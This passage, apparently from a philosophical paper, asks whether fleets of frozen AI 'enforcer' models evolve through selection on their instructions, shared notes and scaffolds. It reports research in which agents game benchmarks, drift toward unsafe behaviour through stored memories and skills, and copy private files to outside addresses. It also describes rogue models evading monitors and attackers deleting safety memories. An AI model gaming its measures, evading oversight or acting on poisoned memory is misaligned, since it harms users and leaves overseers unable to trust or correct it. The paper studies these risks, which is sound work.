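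Copies of a model with the same name may have different weights. An operator can round the weights to fewer digits (quantization) to run the model on fewer or cheaper chips. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) checked 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. The outputs of 11 did not match those of the weights Meta had released. Because sampling can make answers differ even when the weights are the same, the test compared many answers to see whether each service produced each kind of answer as often as the original did. In trials on known distortions, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% with about ten samples per prompt, so it can miss some. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to unofficial resellers of well-known models. One reseller's "GPT-5" gave outputs statistically distinct from those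 of the official model on mathematics and science questions.

A client could therefore believe it had 10,000 copies of one enforcer when it actually had several kinds. If some were compressed, they could spread just because they cost less to run, as version C might have done.

Differences between versions are usually even larger, because a new version has had more training, and suppliers also use different data and designs. *Beyond Reproducibility* found that rounding noise is of similar size in different models, and concluded that gaps in their test scores more likely come from the probabilities the models assign or the length of their answers than from noise.

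### One fleet with two sets of instructions

Suppose the developer again starts 10,000 instances with identical weights, but gives 5,000 of them one set of standing instructions and 5,000 another. Each group is spread evenly over easy and hard districts. Under the careful set, an enforcer closes a case only when a second scan finds no trace of the rogue model. Under the quick set, it closes the case as soon as the suspicious program stops. Rogue models sometimes stop one program and start another elsewhere, so the rogue model is still running in 5% of the cases closed under the careful set and 30% of those closed under the quick set.

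The client counts closed cases. The quick enforcers close more, so the client drops the careful instructions and starts 5,000 new instances with the quick ones. The fitness values are 0 and 2, as in the fleet divided by district, but this time the change lasts. The average share of falsely closed cases rises from 17.5% to 30% without any change to the weights. The covariance term accounts for all 12.5 points of the rise, and the second term is zero because the new instances start with the same instructions as the survivors.

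If the developer had by chance sent all the careful enforcers to hard districts, the client might have dropped them because of where they worked. The fleet would still have ended up with the quick instructions. But by Godfrey-Smith's causal test that would be drift, because the instructions would not have caused the difference in results.

Once only one set of instructions is left, the client has nothing to choose between until somebody writes another. Boudry, summarising examples from Müller and colleagues, notes that AI developers already improve system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before any request, through repeated rounds of variation and selection.

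The sceptic's second premise is therefore true of the weights within one version but false of deployed enforcers and successive versions. The number of instances is also a poor measure of variation, since the fleet with two sets of instructions has 10,000 members but only two variants.

A developer could make a whole fleet of enforcers uniform by fixing their instructions, banning stored notes, using one type of chip and verifying checksums for the scaffold as well as the weights. It would also help if developers signed each variant and recorded where its prompts, memories and adapters came from, as Rana and Singh propose. But enforcers in a uniform fleet share the same blind spots, so a rogue model that gets past one can probably get past the others. Developers therefore have a practical reason to make their enforcers differ.

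## Reproduction when someone else does the copying

The sceptic's third premise is that copies of a frozen model have no offspring, because the developer makes every copy. This combines a general claim, that a thing does not reproduce if others copy it, with a narrower one, that no running enforcer is the parent of another. Biologists know many exceptions to the general claim, including some of the clearest cases of evolution. The narrower claim is much harder to answer.

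### Viruses, orchards and maize

A virus cannot copy itself. It enters a cell, and the cell copies the viral genes and makes the protein coats for new virus particles. Viruses evolve all the same. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Individuals*, sorts the things that reproduce into three kinds:

- **Simple reproducers**, such as bacteria, contain their own copying machinery, though they still need food and suitable surroundings.
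- **Collective reproducers**, such as people and oak trees, consist of smaller things that can reproduce in their own right.
- **Scaffolded reproducers**, such as viruses and genes, rely on machinery outside themselves. (The term has nothing to do with the scaffold of software around an AI model.)

A file of weights would be a scaffolded reproducer, if it is a reproducer at all, because servers do the copying.

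Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, argues that parents can reproduce without passing material to their offspring. This matters for AI models because a server that loads one receives only numbers, whereas a virus particle is a physical object with physical descendants. The philosopher James Griesemer's account of reproduction requires offspring to consist partly of material from their parents, but Godfrey-Smith rejects that requirement because of retroviruses such as HIV. The infected cell makes both the RNA and the protein of each new particle, so apart from accidental recycling, the old particle determines the new one's form but contributes no matter. Godfrey-Smith calls this formal reproduction, and loading a model's weights is formal in the same way.

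*Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), a set of reviews of Peter Godfrey-Smith's book of the same name with replies, discusses a case closer to software. The philosopher Daniel Dennett imagines a couple, Herb and Alice, who want a baby. A laboratory sequences their genomes. A computer program then imitates the shuffling of genes that produces sperm and eggs, and combines the results into a new genome, which exists only as a string of letters. A machine builds the DNA from the string, and a doctor places it in a human egg. Godfrey-Smith accepts that the child, Hal, is the offspring of Herb and Alice. He disputes only Dennett's further conclusion that inheritance is fundamentally a matter of transmitting information. If Hal is their offspring, a line of descent can pass through a computer file. *Are synthetic genomes parts of a genetic lineage?*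 similarly treats genomes that laboratories have actually assembled as cases of scaffolded reproduction, within the lineage of the genomes that served as models.

A virus sets off its own copying by entering a cell, but a grafted fruit tree doesn't even do that. Godfrey-Smith notes that every Red Delicious apple tree in the world derives from one tree in Iowa, which growers kept propagating because they liked its apples.

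Maize is a more familiar case of dependence on people. Its wild ancestor, teosinte, has kernels inside a hard casing, while maize kernels sit exposed on the ear (*Genetic, evolutionary and plant breeding insights from the domestication of maize*). Wild plants scatter their seed, which makes harvesting harder, and early farmers selected against this trait. *Seed shattering* describes its loss as the milestone of domestication in seed crops, partly because it leaves the plants more dependent on people for propagation. Maize spread beyond a limited area of southern Mexico entirely through human action (*A Geospatial Modelling Approach Integrating Archaeobotany and Genetics to Trace the Origin*). It is less certain whether maize could survive without people. *Spread of volunteer and feral maize plants in Central Europe* describes maize growing outside fields in Austria, but it also quotes an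 Irish study that noted the lack of even anecdotal evidence for feral maize populations.

Maize has offspring despite this. But it makes its own seed, so the apple trees are a closer match to a file that a developer copies.

Outsiders can supply the conditions for selection to things that lack them. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* calls this ecological scaffolding. The surroundings impose Darwinian properties on a group, and selection then acts at the group level. Engineers can create such surroundings on purpose, and a company that starts, compares and replaces whole fleets of enforcers comes close to doing so.

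### Replicators and vehicles

Richard Dawkins required even less. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976) he introduced the idea of a replicator, which he later defined as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) points out that genes need a great deal of machinery to be copied, and that no biologist has ever believed a strand of DNA on a glass slide might start copying itself, though some critics took Dawkins to mean this. It compares the machinery to a photocopier, which does all the work even though people care only about what is on the page.

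By this definition a master copy is a replicator. Dawkins looked for accurate copying, many copies and long life of the pattern rather than of any one physical copy, and a file of weights does well on all three. Instances resemble what Dawkins called vehicles. Replicators produce vehicles, whose effects on the world help the replicators become more numerous. He counted organisms as vehicles rather than replicators, partly because an organism cannot pass on changes in its own structure, and an instance can't either. A stain on a page appears on its photocopy, but the developer never copies from an instance, so any changes it picks up disappear with it.

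*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes two more of Dawkins's distinctions. An active replicator, unlike a passive one, influences its own chances of being copied. A germ-line replicator, unlike a dead-end one, is a potential ancestor. The master copy of an enforcer is active because the behaviour of its instances affects how many more a client orders. It is also germ-line because the developer may build the next version from it, whereas the weights in an instance's working memory are a dead-end replicator.

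It takes very little to be a replicator, though. An office memo becomes one as soon as somebody photocopies it. Under Dawkins's definition, a replicator doesn't have to copy itself, but meeting the definition doesn't guarantee that the copying will lead to any evolution worth worrying about.

### Hearts, body cells and the master copy

The sceptic can give up the general claim and still hold that no instance is another's parent. Godfrey-Smith notes that hearts and enzymes recur without forming parent-offspring lines. A mammal's heart closely resembles those of many generations ago, but each embryo grows its own from the genome it received from its parents, so a scar on a mother's heart does not appear on her daughter's. Likewise, a cell builds each enzyme molecule from a gene, never from an older enzyme. Instances recur in the same way. Tonight's enforcer resembles last night's because both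 came from the master copy.

In unusual cases, one instance might count as a parent. Suppose a server crashes and its replacement fetches the weights from a neighbouring server because that is quicker than fetching them from the developer. The neighbouring instance could then reasonably be called a parent in the formal sense, as a retrovirus can. But the file is identical wherever it comes from, so the new instance inherits nothing it would not have had anyway.

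Body cells are a harder comparison because they do have parents. A skin cell divides into two skin cells, which inherit its mutations. By Godfrey-Smith's rough figures, each letter of DNA has about a 3 in 10 billion chance of changing in a division, and a human cell has about 6 billion letters, so each division introduces about 1.8 mutations. Two cells that are each 40 divisions from their common ancestor are 80 divisions apart, so they differ at about 144 places. Body cells therefore have variation, heredity and differences in reproduction. But an advantage that one body cell gains over another has little long-term effect, because a new human being starts from germ cells (an egg and a sperm). Godfrey-Smith describes body cells as partly "de-Darwinized" because the evolution of animals has removed much of their ability to evolve by themselves.

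Cancer is the exception, because its cells compete and multiply within one body. Instances of a frozen model have even less scope to evolve this way than healthy cells do, because they don't divide or accumulate differences in their weights.

The master copy plays the part of the germ line. It is also a bottleneck, a stage at which the life cycle narrows to a single starting point, as it does when an animal begins as a single fertilised cell. Godfrey-Smith explains that bottlenecks matter for evolution because growth starts afresh, so a small change at that stage can have many effects later. If an engineer alters the master copy of an enforcer, all 10,000 instances started the next day will have the alteration.

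Some organisms, however, such as oaks, don't keep a separate germ line. In people, the cells that will become eggs and sperm separate from the rest early in life. In an oak, a mutation in the growing tip of a branch passes to the cells that extend the branch, and can end up in the branch's pollen and acorns. After a few hundred years, two branches of one oak are distinct evolutionary lines.

The champagne grape Pinot meunier has a mutation that its seeds would not carry. The growing tips of a grapevine have three layers of cells, and only the middle one gives rise to pollen and ovules. Pinot meunier differs from its close relative Pinot noir by a mutation in one of the other layers, which makes the plant smaller, changes its leaves and ripens the grapes earlier. The mutation has lasted because growers have propagated the vine from cuttings for hundreds of years, and a cutting includes all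 three layers.

The grower's method of copying therefore decided what was heritable. An enforcer that starts from the master copy alone is like a vine grown from seed, because it inherits nothing from the working life of an earlier instance. If the developer also carries over an instance's notes or edited instructions, that is like taking a cutting. Training the next version on records of what instances did is closer to the oak, where events in the branches can reach the seed. What happens to an instance affects later ones only through feedback of this kind into what they start with. Without it, an instance that takes a bribe from a rogue model has no influence on its successors.

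### What could the evolving individual be?

If instances are not the individuals that evolve, something else might be. Godfrey-Smith applies the usual three conditions to genes, organisms, groups, artifacts and ideas. Among AI enforcers, there are four candidates. A *configuration* here means everything a new instance starts with, including the weights, scaffold, stored notes and settings.

| Candidate | Do they differ? | Do successors take after them? | Can one leave several successors? |
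|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | Not in their weights | No, they take after the master copy | No |
| Configuration | Yes | Yes, until someone edits it | Yes, if clients order more of it |
| Version | Yes | Yes, so far as retraining preserves its traits | Yes, if developers build several from it |
| Lineage of versions | Yes, between developers | Yes, within each line | Only if the line branches |

The last column matters because a single unbranched line of enforcers looks more like one animal growing up than a population evolving. Suppose a developer replaces version 1 with version 2, and version 2 with version 3. Each version has exactly one successor. Godfrey-Smith discusses a similar case, the metamorphosis of a caterpillar into a butterfly. One could call the caterpillar a parent, but it can only ever have one "offspring". He notes that when no member of a population has more than one offspring,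 members can differ in fitness only if the population keeps shrinking.

Selection among versions therefore needs branches. Branches exist if the developer trains five candidates from version 2 and releases one, or if several companies build on the same open model and customers stop using some of the resulting models. The branches need not reach the market, so outsiders may never hear of the four candidates the developer discarded.

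Some theorists would say this asks too much. Papale does not require parents. Arthur's *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) does not require a population either, and treats Lewontin's conditions as only one way cumulative selection can happen. According to *Populations without Reproduction* (2022), a population needs only a source of new members and a memory of what came before. A developer's servers provide the new members, and its archive of weights, code and test results provides the memory.

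If that is right, premise 3 fails even though no instance has a parent. But it fails for the whole process of making enforcers, including the engineers who decide what goes into the archive, so it doesn't follow that the instances have acquired a stake in how many copies there are.

More than one of the candidates can evolve at the same time. Godfrey-Smith describes groups whose members evolve vigorously while whole groups only occasionally split or die out. He also describes groups that are uniform inside, where most of the evolution is among the groups. For enforcers, a client might choose among configurations every week while a developer chooses among versions twice a year. Which of these processes causes more evolution is an empirical question.

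### Dalla Riva's conditions for evolving models

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, takes whole trained models and their lineages as the individuals. Training a single model is then development, like the growth of an embryo, and selection happens when people copy, modify, keep or abandon finished models. Proposition 43 in that paper gives the conditions under which this counts as a Darwinian process. Over a fixed period:

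1. New models inherit much of their structure from parent models. This may be the weights, the architecture, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), the training recipe or the dataset.
2. Because of changes to what they inherit, lineages differ in their encodings, that is, in which states of the world a model tells apart and which it treats as the same.
3. The greater a lineage's expected success in deployment, the more likely people are to copy it, keep it, fine-tune it, distil it (train another model to imitate it) or use it as the base for further training.
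4. Success depends on the performance of the whole trained model across the relevant tasks.

If all four conditions hold, whole models have heredity (from the first condition), variation (from the second) and differential reproduction (from the last two). The practical question is whether a given set of models meets these conditions.

For enforcers, the first two conditions probably hold most of the time, since companies rarely build from scratch and no two versions are alike. The third is less certain. A developer may retire its most successful enforcer because the chips it runs on are out of date, or build the next one from a different general-purpose model that happened to be ready. If success hardly affects which enforcers people build on, the population changes without selection for success. The fourth condition is problematic when a client judges an enforcer by one number, such as cases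 closed.

Dalla Riva then asks when the standard mathematics of evolving populations applies to models, which requires stronger assumptions. Fitness must depend only on how well a model's encoding serves the tasks, not on how common the model is. The chance of becoming a parent must be proportional to fitness. Offspring must inherit the parent's encoding apart from mutations, and the population's next state must depend only on its present state. Under these assumptions, selection on average favours models that distinguish the situations their tasks require them to distinguish. An enforcer under such selection would get better at telling a rogue model from a customer's legitimate job, which is not a self-serving trait.

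But enforcers are a poor fit for these assumptions. The rogue models that survive will be those that get past the most common enforcer, so an enforcer may do worse because it is common. Enforcers' tasks also change as the rogue models change. Dalla Riva's list of serious failures includes strong dependence on how common a variant is, rapid change in the tasks, and engineers changing the goal itself. In simulations with very small language models, selection lowered average error weakly but persistently. Dalla Riva considers the assumptions more plausible there than in commercial markets, and does not claim that today's industry meets them.

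### Language models that make their own offspring

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, November 2026) reports experiments with models that do have offspring. Each model carries a genome, a text of a few thousand characters that serves as both a computer program and training data. Given the prompt "Let there be life!", the model writes out its genome one character at a time. Software that Hintze calls "the box" then runs this text as a program, which builds a new model and trains it to write the same text in response to the same prompt.

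These models are also scaffolded reproducers, because the box runs the programs and samples the characters. But the box never inspects or edits a genome, and it prevents a new model from copying its parent's file, so new models can inherit only through the text.

Mutations here come from the random sampling that makes two answers from a chatbot differ. Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, wrote the first genome, which had 1,791 characters and produced a model with about 1.2 million weights. Hintze followed it for three generations and took 20 offspring in each. Of these, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies, and all the others were dead. One of the dead, for example, misspelled the name of the file where the box looks for the trained model. To test whether a harmless mutation would be inherited, Hintze added comments to the genome, which the program carries but does not run. In one offspring,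 "ever" became "evs." in a comment. All 20 of its offspring had the same error, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those.

To test selection, Hintze started with a deliberately bad copier. Only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. Its genome included 48 lines that acted as genes by jointly setting such things as the size of the model and how fast it learned. A population of 100 models received equal computing budgets, and the number of offspring k that each could produce was

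k = max(0, ⌊(B − C)/R⌋)

where B is the budget, C is the cost of training the model, R is the cost of each offspring, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. With a budget of 40 trillion operations, a training cost of 15.6 trillion and a cost of 1 trillion per offspring, the ancestor could produce 24. The software pooled all the offspring and drew 100 at random for the next generation. Nobody graded the models, but those that copied themselves badly left few descendants that worked.

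After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies. Two mutations accounted for the improvement. Each deleted a line break and so disabled two genes; one made the model slightly wider and the other made it learn faster. All 88 working models in the last generation had both mutations in their lineage.

Selection favoured whatever the set-up rewarded, even when this led to extinction. In an earlier run, Hintze chose parents by copying speed alone. A mutant that barely trained its model took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17, but its offspring could not copy themselves, and the population died out in generation 18. Traits that were not under selection decayed. One lineage carried 100 facts that had no effect on its survival. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines that stored them had mutated, and the model answered 84 of the questions correctly.

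An enforcer produces reports and shutdowns, which nobody uses as instructions for building the next enforcer. In Hintze's main experiment, a model left more descendants by being good at copying itself. Enforcers don't copy themselves, so while developers control the copying, skill at it gives an enforcer no advantage. Selection can favour only traits that affect people's decisions to keep, buy or build on enforcers.

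Hintze also tried a setup closer to what developers do, in which models passed on their weights directly. Each model now wrote a program that copied its weights and changed a few of them at random. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates and selected for success at a simple game of catching small blocks and avoiding large ones. The average score rose from 50% to between 57% and 60%, then stalled. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out as damage accumulated. Twelve survived because a mutation had turned the instruction that alters the weights into a comment, so the program skipped it. From then on, every child was identical to its parent. Models like this take over because none of their offspring are broken, and evolution then stops. To prevent this, Hintze gave identical children a fitness of zero in 80 further populations, and all of them died out.

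Copying larger models this way takes a lot of computing time. Hintze trained a new model on the output of Qwen3-0.6B, a small commercial model. After 2 billion tokens, which took about two days on a rented data-centre chip, the new model's advantage over guessing on standard tests was about a third of its parent's. Making a hundred copies of higher quality would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. Hintze therefore thinks that large models are unlikely to evolve like this for now, but suggests an alternative that the experiments did not test, in which a model copies its weights exactly and then fine-tunes the copy on a set of training texts that it inherits and varies. Developers already do something similar when they retrain an enforcer, except that they choose the training texts themselves.

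## Inheritance through memory and scaffolds while the weights stay frozen

Retraining a large model is expensive, so most AI agents keep the same frozen weights while in service, but many still learn. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a store of skills, or saved procedures, outside the model. For each new task, the agent fetches a skill that looks relevant, carries it out, and edits the store according to how the task went. Its weights stay the same, but its behavior changes because it reads different skills before it acts.

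An enforcer needs this ability more than most agents do, because rogue models keep changing how they avoid detection. But if instances can read one another's notes, they inherit information that the master copy doesn't contain.

### How a rule spreads through a fleet's notes

Suppose a developer gives its 10,000 enforcers a shared notebook. Every night the same steps repeat:

1. An instance that has closed a case writes a note on how it did so.
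2. Software scores each note by how quickly the instances that read it closed their own cases.
3. The software drops some of the notes with low scores and makes extra copies of those with high scores, so that more of the fleet reads them.
4. The next day the developer starts fresh instances from the master copy. They read the notes, act on them, and write new notes that mostly repeat the advice they followed.

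The advice in most notes is to check that a suspicious program is an unauthorised model before touching it. In the other 5%, the advice is to freeze first, suspending the program at once and checking afterwards. Freezing first gives a rogue model no time to move, so cases close faster. It also interrupts some customers' legitimate jobs, but the score doesn't count those interruptions. Suppose the software therefore keeps and copies freeze-first notes 1.2 times as often as the rest.

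The ratio of freeze-first notes to other notes starts at 5/95 and grows by a factor of 1.2 each night, so after n nights it is (5/95) × 1.2ⁿ. Since 1.2²⁰ is about 38.3, the ratio after 20 nights is about 2.02. Freeze-first notes then make up 2.02/3.02 of the notebook, or about 67%.

| Nights | Share of notes that say "freeze first" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 15 | 45% |
| 20 | 67% |
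| 30 | 93% |

The share rises by less than one percentage point on the first night, reaches 16% after a week, and passes half on the seventeenth night. Throughout, the checksum of the weights on every server matches that of the master copy.

The notebook meets all three of Lewontin's conditions. The notes vary, because random sampling leads two instances to describe similar cases differently, and the notebook preserves these differences after the shift ends. The notes are heritable, because software copies them exactly and instances tend to write down the advice they have just followed. They also differ in fitness, by a ratio of 1.2 to 1. In the Price equation, let the trait be 1 for a freeze-first note and 0 for any other. As long as copies keep their advice, the second term is zero and the covariance term accounts for the whole rise in freeze-first notes.

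Even if the sceptic is right that instances don't vary in their weights and have no offspring, the fleet will still change its behaviour through selection, because its stored rules evolve. Like a virus, a stored rule depends on outside machinery to copy it, and the instances are part of that machinery.

Developers already build systems of this kind. *Darwinian Memory* (2026) describes one for agents that operate software through its graphical interface. It reuses stored plans, mutates them and purges bad ones, without any training. Over time the ratio of bad plans to good ones settles at a level that depends on the odds that the model writes a flawed plan and on how many flawed plans the system's check misses for each one it catches. In the enforcers' notebook the check measures only how quickly cases close, so it misses every wrongful freeze.

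Some notes may spread without doing anything, as blue leaves spread among tall plants. If a useless note sits beside a useful one, instances that read both will do well, and both notes will get the credit. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) addresses this with a method called Anchor. The agent picks out the decisions that mattered in a finished task and extracts a memory from each. Anchor then replays the original decision and screens for memories that shift it in the intended direction. With two different frozen models, it did better than the methods it was compared with on simulated household tasks and online shopping. The replay is close to Godfrey-Smith's causal test for selection. It would remove useless notes from the notebook but not "freeze first", which does make cases close faster.

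Good rules can also disappear. A note such as "phone the hospital before you touch its servers" hardly ever helps to close a case, so the software would probably drop it. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an attacker can also cause a system to merge or delete a safety-critical memory. According to the paper, later agents then have no record that the constraint existed, and it is permanently lost unless somebody reintroduces it. That may be slightly too strong, because the same frozen model could write the rule again, though only after another similar incident.

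### Experiments with memory

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether stored experience alone can make an agent less safe. They let a coding agent built on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a set of software bugs for three rounds and summarise the strategies it had used. Then they sent it requests for harmful code, with the summaries in its context. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% before the bug-fixing rounds to 54.4% afterwards, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The weights were the same in both tests.

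Another of their experiments resembles the enforcers' notebook more closely. A simulated customer-service agent kept records of what it had done and how customers had rated it. The researchers ran it for 100 rounds and gave it ten test queries after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable until it collapsed at round 60. The researchers found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as the way to get high ratings. One rated event was enough, which suggests a bad rule can sometimes take hold much faster than in the 20-night example.

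To see how common this was, the researchers wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and feedback. Seven leading models of the time then had to handle a new query. Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action with the best past record in more than 60% of cases, even though it harmed the user or the business. None of the models did so in any case without the stored history, which shows that the memory caused the behaviour. The 60% figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the histories to make a bad shortcut look successful.

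The histories in those cases were misleading. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with fixed weights on web browsing and household chores. Unsafe behaviour increased in all seven, even though the agents stored only experience from harmless tasks. When OpenAI's GPT-4o kept adding to its memory as it worked, the success rate of harmful requests in one browsing test rose from 37% to 51%. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it rose from 17% to 22%.

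Longer prompts alone can make models less reliable, so the researchers replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length. The rates went back to 38% and 17%. The content of the memories was therefore responsible, although each memory was harmless. Zhao and colleagues explain that successful tasks leave records of how to get things done but hardly any of when to stop. The agents became even less safe when they retrieved more memories at a time.

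An enforcer's notebook would probably be lopsided in the same way. If most notes describe successful shutdowns, the fleet may become more likely to shut programs down, even if every note is correct. Adding records of restraint might not solve the problem. When the researchers mixed in records of refusals, unsafe behaviour fell, but the agents also completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they refused too much. Similarly, an enforcer might leave rogue models alone because its notebook is full of warnings about mistaken shutdowns.

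This study is good evidence for heredity, because what earlier runs stored changes what later runs do. It is weak evidence for selection, because the memories accumulated without competing. The refund case comes closer to selection, since a rating determined which behaviour the agent repeated.

In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) isolated the inherited part most carefully. Between tasks they deleted files, running programs, chat history and everything else except the agent's library of skills, so any lasting change in behaviour had to come through the library. Each run had 21 tasks in blocks of three, with blocks of malicious tasks alternating with blocks of related harmless ones. The agent's learning method updated the library after each block. The last three tasks were harmless and took place in a new session that could read the library but not change it.

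In one of their examples, a user asks a coding agent to set up an automatic step that sends private configuration files to a team address, and to save this as the standard procedure. Many tasks later, somebody asks for the standard setup on a new project. The agent follows the saved skill and writes a step that sends the private file to the outside address, whereas the same request is safe without the skill.

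The researchers tested 21 combinations of four agents and several published learning methods. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, and 15 carried harm into the new session. Saving skills increased success on harmless tasks in 15 combinations, but it also increased harm on malicious tasks in 17. A developer who chose a learning method by usefulness alone would miss this increase in harm. Nine of the 21 tasks were attacks, so these figures apply to agents under heavy pressure. That is less of an objection for an enforcer, because it works among systems that would benefit from corrupting it.

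### Scaffolds that agents rewrite

An agent that can write code can edit its scaffold as well as its notes. The best-known experiment is the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested changes instead of requiring proof. They started with one coding agent, made up of a frozen language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and a simple scaffold with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files.

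In each iteration the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It is more likely to pick agents with higher scores or fewer children. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes one new feature, and writes it into a copy of its code. The system then tests this child on programming problems. It discards children that no longer run or can no longer edit code and adds the rest to the archive, even those that score worse than their parents.

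After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of problems on SWE-bench, a test based on real software bugs, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included more precise editing tools, repeated attempts at a problem, and a second call to a model to pick the best one. In a side experiment with a different goal, one variant got a perfect score by getting around the measure without fixing the fault.

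Zhang and colleagues then swapped the language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench problems and the evolved scaffold solved 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the original solved 23.0% and the evolved one 33.0%. The agents had therefore inherited the improvements through their code, which also worked with weights that had not been used during its evolution.

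This is cumulative selection by any of the definitions discussed earlier. Children differ from their parents, start with their parents' code, and reproduce at rates that depend on their scores. The archive was important. Twice in the best agent's ancestry, a child scored lower than its parent, but a later descendant beat all its predecessors. When the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest agent, one bad change made later improvements harder. When they let the original agent write all the changes, progress levelled off early.

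*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides selection with a measure based on an agent's clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task.

A harmless-looking change to a scaffold can also make an agent less safe. Shao and colleagues used a program to optimise a coding agent's workflow for 20 iterations, scoring it only on ordinary programming problems. The winning workflow wrote three answers, then combined them or chose among them. The agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the choosing step favoured detailed answers, and more detailed answers to harmful requests are often more dangerous.

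*Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically revises an agent's whole scaffold, or harness, as it plays video games. The agent starts a Pokémon game with little more than the screen, a text map and the buttons. At intervals, without restarting the game, the same language model rereads the recent play, looks for failures, and edits the agent's instructions, specialised sub-agents, skills and memory. On *Pokémon Emerald*, the system with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached all the milestones for a median cost of $130, while an unrevised minimal scaffold reached 98% for $215. Revision made results worse with Flash-Lite, a much weaker model, which reached 20% of the milestones with the minimal scaffold and at most 13% with the revised ones.

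The scaffold in such a run evolves only in a loose sense. The model edits a single scaffold in place, so the change resembles the development of one organism more than selection in a population. Some selection does occur inside the scaffold, because the model deletes sub-agents that have not been useful. Scaffolds can also pass from one run to the next. On *Pokémon Red*, runs that began with the scaffold from an earlier run, and went on revising it, reached every milestone in fewer button presses than runs that started from nothing. If a developer started five runs from the best scaffold and kept the best result, the lineage would branch and selection among scaffolds could begin.

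Agents can come to rely heavily on what they have saved. In *Continual Harness*, a later post about the same system, Karten reports that saved skills produced 62% of the system's actions across 25 puzzle games.

Karten and colleagues also describe what can happen when a saved rule is wrong. In an earlier project, where people helped improve the scaffold, an agent playing *Pokémon Yellow Legacy* kept overshooting an item in a menu. It deleted an old tool, wrote a new one, and stored a note that it must use the new tool "as intended and trust its output". The agent didn't call the tool in the format the scaffold required, and it was stuck for 1,003 turns, about three and a half hours. The note may have made the problem worse.

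### Breeding, wiping and fleet learning

Viktor Müller and his co-authors cite the Darwin Gödel Machine as a technique that is moving closer to evolution outside human control. Boudry disagrees. He points out that its builders chose the benchmarks, and that success on those benchmarks largely determines which agents have offspring. None of the agents reproduces in the wild. He therefore counts it as domestication, or breeding. He seems right about this system, since Zhang and colleagues also fixed the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, which the agents could not change. But by calling it breeding, Boudry concedes that selection took place with frozen weights. He is answering the sceptic's second question, about which traits selection favours.

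The reply is weaker for an enforcer that has to learn from new cases. A programming benchmark has tests that show whether an answer works, and its bugs do not adapt to avoid being fixed. Rogue models adopt new disguises that older benchmarks do not contain, so the notebook's scores must come from live cases, in which the truth is often uncertain and the rogue models affect the result. Suppose a rogue model learns to go quiet whenever an enforcer freezes one of its programs, and to start another elsewhere. The case closes quickly, the note that recommended freezing gets a high score, and the rogue model has in effect helped to choose the fleet's rules.

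Unlike a dog breeder, who sees the dogs, the developer may know very little about what it is breeding. If each of the 10,000 instances writes one note a night, nobody will read them all. No one chose the rule "freeze first", though the developer did choose the score. Boudry can answer that the developer will change the score once customers complain. That is probably true of the interrupted jobs, because customers notice them, but it is less clear for rules whose harm no customer sees, such as closing a case without looking for a second copy of the rogue model.

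Another reply is that the developer can wipe the notebook, and the next morning's instances will then behave exactly as the master copy did on the first day. Nobody can restore a species to an earlier state in this way. If the developer wiped the notebook after every tenth night, and the share of freeze-first notes started again from 5% each time, that share would never exceed 25%.

Erasing an enforcer's memory also erases everything useful in it. An enforcer without memory treats every disguise as new. Engineers could write all the notes themselves, but then the fleet would learn only as fast as the engineers do, which weakens the case for enforcers, because that case rests on software being faster than people.

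Developers will therefore probably want to delete only the bad notes. In the example, if an audit removes a fraction d of the freeze-first notes each night, the ratio of freeze-first notes to others changes by a factor of 1.2 × (1 − d), so it grows if d is below one sixth and shrinks if d is above it. With d at 10%, freeze-first notes still reach 20% of the notebook after 20 nights. With d at 20%, they fall to about 2%. An audit that catches only one bad note in five is enough here because the bad notes' advantage is small. If the advantage were 2 to 1, the audit would have to remove more than half of them every night.

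These calculations assume that the audit removes every kind of bad note equally well. In practice it would miss some wordings more often than others, and those wordings would spread, as resistant bacteria do under antibiotics.

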